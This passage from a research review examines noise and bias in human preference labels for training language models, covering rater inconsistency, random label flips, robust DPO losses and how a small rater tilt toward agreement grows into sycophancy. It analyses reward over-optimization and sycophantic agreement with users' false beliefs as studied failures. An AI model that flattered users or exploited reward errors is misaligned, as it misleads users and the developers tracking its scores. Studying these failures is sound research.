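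The classification is weaker evidence than the examples. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as support for their categories. But they had already judged stable preferences implausible for such content, so the result largely follows from their rules. They also selected only cases with inconsistent scores. As they acknowledge, nobody can calculate how often raters contradict themselves without knowing how many exact repeats received similar scores.

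Some of these repeats may have appeared together rather than on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed raters two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a user's thanks for "very helpful advice", rated 100 and 50. The user is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations, so the identical replies were probably shown side by side.

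That would make the case a test of how people use two sliders rather than whether their views last. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have left it there. Kirk and colleagues warn that rating on such a scale is demanding and adds noise within each person's scores.

### Two wordings of the same request

The PluriHarms test checks whether raters respond to a prompt's meaning or to its wording. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty.

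This matters for the 35.7% figure. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Similar prompts can therefore deserve different scores. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

Their stricter count is more informative. It includes differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction when one prompt should score higher than the other. It classed 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher, and some of those decisions are debatable. For instance, a question about self-injury was supposed to seem less harmful when the user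 claimed to want to avoid the risks, but a suspicious rater might not believe the claim.

Comparing the average scores within each of the three equivalent pairs shows which inconsistencies cancel out. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The averages were close because raters differed in which prompt they scored higher.

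Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. One rater gave them 100 and 0. The raters as a group reacted more strongly to one wording, so adding more raters would not remove the 15-point shift. The shift may come from a shared bias, or the prompts may not have been equivalent. The higher-rated prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other is about maximizing power output.

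### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that less consistent raters judged prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. They also report that removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, treating inconsistency as random noise would make a safety dataset too permissive.

PluriHarms measured inconsistency with a ratio. It grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in the same rater's scores on randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across the random prompts.

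This ratio doesn't measure whether raters contradict themselves, because every prompt in a theme is different. Suppose two raters use the whole scale across the dataset. In one theme, the first gives every prompt 100, while the second gives the harmless prompts 0 and the dangerous ones 100. The second rater has a higher ratio and a lower average, but she may just be better at telling the prompts apart.

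Random answers could also look permissive. A rater who moved the slider at random would average 50, so she would seem lenient on prompts that careful raters score at 80 and strict on prompts they score at 6. Whether she seemed lenient or strict overall would depend on which prompts the dataset contains.

The figure of 18.6% also seems too high. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure appears to add the two together. The reported shift of 13.2 points in the average rating is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half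 as much.

Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily, so some verdicts would probably change if they kept a random half of the raters. They don't report that comparison.

Removing raters may not be the right remedy. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. In the researchers' statistical model, lasting differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ratio, compared with about 51% for differences between themes. So the ratio depends much more on the theme than on the rater. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

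### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. This reply is only partly convincing, because a rater can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting, where most people would pay the least attention.

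Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle inconsistent raters. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate how reliable each rater is or how hard each item is, and a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts can be treated as weakly preferring A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they argue that developers should discard answers that carry no information and improve the questions behind answers that depend on the wording, whereas a single noise model treats both kinds of answer the same way.

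The first kind of answer does limited damage to pairwise labels, since random choices favour neither response. There is more reason for a separate diagnosis when wording or layout pushes many raters the same way, because a reliability estimate based on agreement would then be higher for the raters who were swayed.

Planned repeats would provide better evidence and needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The same researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals precisely. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

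### Choices that raters don't remember

Both datasets contain numerical ratings, while preference training mostly uses choices between two responses. A rater who becomes stricter during the day may lower all her scores without changing which response she prefers. Slovic's experiments with gamblers also show that people can rank options differently when they choose between them than when they assign them numbers.

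In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each make 20 choices between paired responses from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset and explain some of those choices. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response in place of the chosen one. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

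This suggests that people remember little about many of their choices, but not that they would choose differently next time. The swap came after the choice, so the original label was still correct. The page also showed only one response, which made the change hard to spot. Some participants may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. A more direct test would be to show people the same pair again days later and record whether they make the same choice.

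### Consistent raters with different criteria

Repeating items can't reveal every problem. Two raters who interpret "helpful" differently can each give the same answers on a retest as they did the first time, even if neither is judging what the developer had in mind.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of disagreement among experts. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 model-written responses to invented mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for numerical ratings, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On one of the eight qualities they rated, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

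In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches: one put safety first, another emphasized keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence on their own, since Wu's participants justified choices they hadn't made. But the ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Part of that gap could come from some psychiatrists scoring more harshly overall, which wouldn't change how each one ranks two responses. The negative alpha is harder to dismiss, though with only three raters it may not hold for psychiatrists in general.

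Developers can look for differing interpretations by interviewing raters or by asking about specific qualities instead of general helpfulness. The psychiatrists disagreed even with a detailed rubric, so better instructions may not settle what counts as good care.

### Raters under shared strain

A rater's judgment might also shift with her working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress could lead raters to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Raters who have the same contractor, schedule and distressing material might all shift in the same direction.

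This hypothesis has a proposed test but no direct evidence yet. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain mainly among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, not among people who compare chatbot responses.

Such a shift would matter because optimization can amplify it. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating response. That response's overall share of the vote rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. In a Bradley-Terry model, this adds 0.12 to its reward margin over the other response. With β at 0.1, ideal optimization would multiply the odds in its favour by about 3.3.

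Adding raters wouldn't remove this shift, even if each worked independently. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation or the size of the shift among preference raters.

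Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating responses should grow with their exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires companies' records of who labelled what and when. The proposed pilot instead compares three published versions of one open model on 200 prompts, to check whether the predicted style can be measured reliably. It can't show that raters' stress caused that style. Developers could help test the cause by repeating items across raters' rested and strained periods. A rater who sees the same pair twice in one exhausting shift may give the same answer both times, and so look consistent even if strain affected both answers.

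## Randomly flipped labels: how much noise training tolerates

Random errors are the mildest kind of bad label because they favour neither response. Researchers can create them by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of pairs, then training a model on the result. These experiments leave out raters' taste, fatigue and bias, but they show how much random noise harms the model and whether a training method can correct for it.

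### What flips do to a score

Suppose a share P of raters would choose response A over B, and each label then flips with probability ε. A label ends up favouring A if it began that way and stayed, or began the other way and flipped:

noisy share for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Random flips multiply the distance between A's share and 50% by 1 − 2ε. If A was ahead, it stays ahead as long as ε is below one half.

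If 30% of labels are randomly flipped, a response that 95% of raters prefer gets 68% of the labels, and its score lead in a Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.94 to 0.75. A response that 60% prefer gets 54%, and its lead falls from 0.41 to 0.16. Larger leads shrink by a larger proportion because no response can get more than 70% of the labels, which caps every lead at 0.85.

Uniform flips change average win rates by the same increasing linear function. A reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by average win rate, or Borda count, so with unlimited labels the flips don't change its ranking. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so it would pick the same response. Developers who use reinforcement learning could offset much of the shrinkage by lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

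Reward models behave roughly like this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while their predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. Wu flipped labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset and found that flipping 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The formula implies the lead on a close pair should halve when 25% of labels are flipped. In Wu's experiment, the average lead halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion.

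### Why noise costs more than the formula suggests

The formula describes unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, shrinking the signal makes it harder to see against chance variation. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound for a simplified language model trained with a noise-corrected form of DPO. The error grows at most in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

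where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. To keep the bound the same as noise rises, n has to grow by 1 / (1 − 2ε)². That means 1.6 times as many labels at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. By this measure, 100,000 labels with 40% flips are worth about 4,000 clean ones.

Overfitting makes label noise more harmful. Most pairs have a single label, so training uses that one label, right or wrong, instead of the 68–32 split in the example above. The loss keeps falling as the score gap grows in the labelled direction. A large model trained on the data several times can therefore memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones. The standard loss makes this easier because its gradient is largest on pairs where the label contradicts the current scores.

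*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that arbitrary labels also reduce accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels, 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary and 53.2% when all of them were. An arbitrary label is correct about half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary is equivalent to flipping roughly 25% of them. Papers that report "50% noise" can mean either that half the labels were arbitrary or that half were flipped.

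### A test with a known right answer

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the first systematic test of how noise affects the language model itself. To know the right label for every pair, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth, which makes it a "gold" reward model. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these responses at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a chosen amount of noise, trained the language model on them with DPO, and counted how often the gold model scored its new responses above those of the starting model. They tested summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, repeating each run five to ten times.

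The label errors came from three kinds of noise. With random noise, every label had the same probability of being flipped. With stochastic noise, the probability of an error depended on the gap between the two responses' gold scores, so most errors fell on close pairs. With Gaussian noise, a random amount was added to each response's gold score and the response with the higher total was labeled as preferred, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

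Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The label requirement above follows the same pattern, less than doubling between 10% and 20% flips but quadrupling between 30% and 40%. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, training made the model slightly worse.

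At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. But none of the three favours any feature of a response. Stochastic noise makes close pairs harder to judge without making raters prefer the longer or more flattering answer, and Gaussian noise is drawn separately for every response. The experiment therefore did not test shared bias, which could do far more damage at the same error rate.

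### How noisy scores lead to over-optimization

Any random rater errors that the reward model learns become fixed once training ends, so it scores some responses too high every time. Optimizing for high scores then favors those responses.

Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and so do the reward model's errors. If the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, the winner's score will be about 2.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above average. A perfect reward model would pick a response about 1.77 above average. In this simple case, choosing from more responses still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Reinforcement learning can do worse because it moves the language model towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's errors may be larger.

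*Two Minds Better Than One*, a 2025 paper on filtering noisy labels, compares two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained on the original helpful-harmless labels and the other trained after 30% of them were flipped. Each was then used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model based on the original labels won 74.3% of its comparisons, and the one based on the flipped labels won 48.7%. Late in training, the flipped-label model's responses got lower and lower scores from a separate public reward model, used as a stand-in for human judgment, as the language model drifted further from its starting point. The 26-point drop in win rate is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, which imply a loss of under 30 points at 30% noise.

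Wu found the same gap between apparent and real progress in best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, Wu used reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels to select from up to 64 responses, then scored the selections with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as noise rose and disappeared when half the labels were flipped. Yet every noisy model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

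In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace paid raters with model judges so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). It was still a poor substitute, because language models trained on human labels got better and then worse as optimization continued, while those trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels showed hardly any decline.

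To restore the over-optimization, Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their labels at random. Training on these labels reproduced the over-optimization, and methods ranked in nearly the same order as with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.98). For evaluation they kept the 13 raters but left out the flips, since uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher. This fits the formula and its finite-data exception, which predict that flips affect training but not the ranking of finished models. The result shows that random noise plus some variety among raters is enough to cause over-optimization, but not that human disagreement consists of random flips.

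### How noisy are public datasets?

Papers on noisy labels often state that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. The range comes from Gao and colleagues' table of earlier results, which gives 19–37% for crowd workers and similar figures for model judges and reward models. These figures measure how often one source of labels disagreed with another. A reward model that disagrees with human labels 35% of the time may itself be wrong, and two people may disagree because their tastes differ. Even if every disagreement were a mistake, either rater could have made it, so each rater's error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate.

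Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give newer estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, software that flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.1% |
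| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | People | 47.8% |

These figures measure how predictable the labels are. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, its 355,456 examples would be only as informative as about 700 clean ones. The figure for the helpful-harmless data may have a simpler explanation. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples, twice the number of training pairs, and their method rates responses one at a time. They seem to have split each pair into one response labeled good and one labeled bad. A rejected response can be good and still lose to a better one, so a model given only that response will often predict the wrong label.

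Predictable labels can also be wrong. If a model judge always preferred longer answers, very few of its labels would be flagged. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from models, once had a scoring bug. Wu notes that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Correcting the loss

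Some remedies keep every label but change what the model learns from it. Let h be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, using DPO's implicit scores if there is no reward model. The ordinary loss is L(h) = −log[1 / (1 + e^−h)], and if the label were reversed, it would be L(−h).

Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(h) + ε × L(−h)

With ε at 0.3, training pushes the model to give the chosen response a 70% chance of winning instead of 100%. This stops it from memorizing single labels by making the gap between the two responses ever larger. Smoothing doesn't undo the flips, though, and it shrinks the margin a second time. In the earlier example, flips reduced a 95% preference to 68%, and smoothing would reduce it further to 57%.

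Debiasing subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. This is the robust DPO loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(h) − ε × L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss works because its average over correct labels, which occur with probability 1 − ε, and flipped labels, which occur with probability ε, equals the clean loss. The terms for the wrong direction cancel, and the coefficients for the right direction add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. With enough data, the 68% therefore returns to 95%.

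The robust loss gives each label more weight. With ε at 0.3, it takes 1.75 times the ordinary loss on the observed label and subtracts 0.75 times the ordinary loss on the reversed label, whether or not the observed label is correct. The ordinary loss stops pushing once a pair is in the labeled order by a wide margin. The robust loss always pushes with at least 0.75 of the ordinary loss's full strength, so on a pair with one label the margin can grow without limit. Debiasing removes the average distortion but doesn't make up for the shortage of information, and it can make overfitting worse. It also requires a value for ε, which developers rarely know. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which tests how well each value works on data held back from training.

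Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flips into the model's prediction. With a = ε / (1 − ε), their loss is

−log[(e^h + a) / (e^h + 1)]

Apart from a constant, this loss is the likelihood of the noisy labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had also written it down but set it aside because its average differs from the clean loss, though both have their minimum in the same place. It also works better on single pairs, because its gradient shrinks both when the model strongly favors the response labeled as better and when it strongly favors the other one. In the latter case the label looks like a mistake, so the model learns less from it, even if the label is correct but surprising.

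### Reweighting, filtering and relabelling

Other remedies adjust training for each pair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the split between raters. If a share q of raters prefers the first response, the method trains against the worst-case value within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ is a setting. With ρ at 0.04, a 55–45 split could plausibly be 45–55, so the model learns no preference, while a 90–10 split becomes 84–16. This weakens the learned preference where raters are divided, without treating any of them as wrong. The method needs several labels per pair or a judge that gives probabilities, because with only one label per pair it reduces to ordinary DPO.

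Weights can also reflect how strongly raters prefer the winner. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) had labels that showed which of two preferences was stronger. When they gave weak preferences equal representation, the model predicted more test labels correctly. But accuracy counts every pair equally, and mistakes on clear pairs matter more, so getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones could make the model's responses worse.

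Filters drop suspicious pairs, usually those with a high loss. A reward model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its existing errors. *Two Minds Better Than One* therefore proposes having two reward models choose each other's training pairs. With 40% of labels randomly flipped, 83% of the pairs this method flagged as most suspicious had flipped labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model and 40% for random picks. Gao and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence pairs helped against some kinds of noise, but a larger β or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) generally did not.

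Relabelling is meant to recover the information in a flipped pair instead of discarding it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes reversing the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength, on the assumption that most were wrong. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, adjust labels gradually during training. Their method compares the model's current score gap on each pair with a running average, then splits the pair's influence between keeping the label, reversing it and treating it as a tie. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave a flipped pair a higher "reverse" weight than an untouched one 73% of the time. That is useful but leaves many errors in both directions, and because the corrections depend on the model's own scores, early mistakes can reinforce themselves. To reduce this risk, Cho and colleagues start with ordinary DPO and phase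 the corrections in.

### Robust methods on clean and noisy data

The table below compares the corrections with ordinary training. The first three rows give a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, and the others give win rates against the starting model. "New" is the method each paper proposes.

| Source and training data | Added flips | Ordinary | Smoothing | Debiasing | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
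| *Two Minds Better Than One*, curated Skywork data | 0% | 83.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 86.2% |
| Same, helpful-harmless | 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| Same, helpful-harmless | 40% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 62.8% | 74.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama 8B reward model | 0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 63.6% | 72.5% |
| Same, Qwen 8B reward model | 0% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Same, helpful-harmless, 3B model with DPO | 0% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
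| Same, helpful-harmless, 3B model with DPO | 40% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Smoothing rarely helped. Debiasing gained 15 points with DPO when 40% of labels were flipped, but lost 2 to 5 points on two datasets with no added noise. This drop is expected from the loss function, because correcting for flips that never happened only adds variance and exaggerates margins. Debiasing also did slightly worse than ordinary training on one dataset with 40% flips, where it should have done better.

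The new methods have the best result in every row, but each was tested by the researchers who proposed it, and a method's ranking can change from one paper to the next. Cho and colleagues compared six robust methods, including their own, with ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback without added flips, their method won 60.7% of comparisons on average and a filtering method called ROPO won 59.6%, while the other four won 50.2% or less and so gained essentially nothing. Across all four datasets in the study, ROPO's average was 46.7%, the lowest of the six, and in one test it won only 12.7%. All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none shows that developers could safely apply one method to every dataset.

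### When a minority taste counts as noise

Every correction for flips needs some way of deciding what a flip is. Debiasing decides by arithmetic, inverting the formula at the start of this section:

estimated true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose raters make no mistakes, and 70% prefer a detailed answer while 30% prefer a short one. A developer who assumes 20% noise will train the model as if 83% preferred the detailed answer, and the gap between the two answers' scores will nearly double, from 0.85 to 1.61. A developer who assumes 30% noise will train the model as if everyone preferred the detailed answer.

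Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the right solution when the assumed noise rate is too high, so they recommend setting it high. But the proof assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better. When people's tastes differ, a high setting makes training ignore the preferences of any minority smaller than the assumed noise rate.

Pan and colleagues' method filters pair by pair, leaving out labels that contradict the consensus among similar texts, so it would discard the labels of a consistent minority along with those of careless raters. Two pairs that *Two Minds Better Than One* labels "non-robust" show how hard it is to tell these apart. In one, the rater chose burglary tips over a refusal. In the other, a new cat owner asks what to buy, and the rater chose the reply "What do you want to know?" over a rambling answer. The second choice is easy to defend. Even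 the first may have followed the instructions, since raters for part of the helpful-harmless dataset were asked only which response was more helpful.

Treating divided pairs as ties would be gentler, but models have trouble recognizing such pairs. When Cho and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, the average weight it gave to "tie" was 0.081 for pairs on which raters were unanimous, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. These averages rise in the expected order, but over 90% of the weight on divided pairs still went to keeping or reversing the label.

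Asking raters to label the same items twice gives a better estimate of ε than measuring disagreement between raters. If raters have stable preferences and make independent errors at rate ε, they will contradict their own earlier labels 2ε(1 − ε) of the time. A project whose raters change 18% of their answers on a retest would then set ε at 10%, however much the raters disagree with one another.

### Errors that depend on the response

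Using a single value of ε also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops this assumption and simulates flips whose probability depends on features of the pair, such as length. As long as that probability stays below one half on every pair, the better response in each pair is still more likely to be labeled as preferred. Above one half, 1 − 2ε is negative and the labels favor the worse response.

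Wu reversed every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, although flipping a random 30% had left much of it. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose stochastic noise made the labels of close pairs close to random but never consistently reversed them. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps did little harm, for reasons that are less clear.

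A bias that raters share, such as favouring longer responses or ones that agree with the user, can produce such reversals even when the overall error rate is modest. Suppose the shorter response is better in a third of pairs, and raters wrongly choose the longer one in 60% of those but make no other mistakes. Only 20% of all labels are wrong, and random noise at that rate does limited damage. But in the pairs where the shorter response is better, it gets just 40% of the labels. A developer who measured the 20% error rate correctly and applied the debiasing formula would lower the shorter response's estimated share in those pairs from 40% to 33%, which would strengthen the bias.

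## Sycophancy: how a small tilt in the labels grows in training

Sycophancy is endorsing a false belief that a user has stated or implied. For example, a user might write that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the model might reply that this is basically right. If raters choose such replies slightly more often than corrections, they share a bias. Researchers have studied this bias at every stage, from the labels to a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew.

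### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset preferred responses that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those comparisons.

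The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also increased a response's chance of winning.

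In a Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 56% of the time scores only 0.24 higher than the alternative. But with β at 0.1, ideal optimization would multiply the odds in the first response's favour by 11.

A response that matches the user's beliefs isn't sycophantic if the user is right, and the regression didn't separate those cases from ones where the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to do so with a model judge. It graded how far each response agreed with the user, on seven levels from strong challenge to explicit validation, and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. They applied the judge to the helpful-harmless data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset labelled by people in five countries.

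| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable response's share of wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the tilt toward agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as valid factual claims. The datasets differed most on claims that deserved a correction. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by a margin of 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in the helpful-harmless data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

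Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. They add that even preferring agreement with valid claims could cause trouble, because a reward model trained on those preferences may learn to favor agreement in general. That seems plausible, since a reward model often can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. But the team trained no models on these labels, and unlike the 2023 regression, their margins don't control for other qualities of the responses.

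Some raters prefer sycophantic answers because they can't spot the error. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to defend them.

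The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

### How optimization enlarges the tilt

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly how much a given tilt in the scores changes a model's behaviour. Call 1/β the optimization strength, so that a larger number means a harder push towards high scores. For any feature of a response, their theorem gives

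change in the feature's average = Cov(feature, e^(strength × score)) / average of e^(strength × score)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the feature tends to accompany high values of the exponential. The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's responses to a prompt.

For sycophancy, the feature is 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The theorem then reduces to a statement about odds:

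new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of e^(strength × score) within each group of responses. Sycophancy grows when M is larger for the agreeing responses.

Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, all agreeing responses have the same score, and all correcting responses have the same score. The agreeing responses then score higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. An optimization strength of 5 multiplies those odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, raising them to 1.9. The trained model then agrees 65.5% of the time, slightly more often than the raters chose agreement.

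If a random 20% of the labels are flipped, every share moves towards one half, so the raters' 60% becomes 56%. The same optimization then raises agreement to 45.5%. The noise weakens the effect, but the model still ends up agreeing more than twice as often as it did at the start. The last column of the table uses the nearly even split in Community Alignment, only to show the effect of a smaller tilt.

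| Optimization strength | 60% of raters favour agreement | The same, with 20% of labels flipped | 52.5% favour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 45.5% | 29% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% | 40% |

Optimization amplifies a tilt toward correction just as strongly. If 60% of raters favoured correction, an optimization strength of 5 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge and almost never defers to the user. This protection weakens as optimization strength increases. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at a strength of 5, and 37% at a strength of 10.

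A small tilt has a larger effect under best-of-N selection. With 16 candidates in the same example, the selected response agrees with the user 97% of the time, however small the tilt, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why a majority for agreement isn't enough

Because real responses vary in quality, the share of raters who favour agreement doesn't determine whether training makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds log[P / (1 − P)], where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response, and average these over the pairs the starting model would produce. If Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the raters' choices, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones.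 The sign of the average predicts whether weak optimization makes the model more or less sycophantic.

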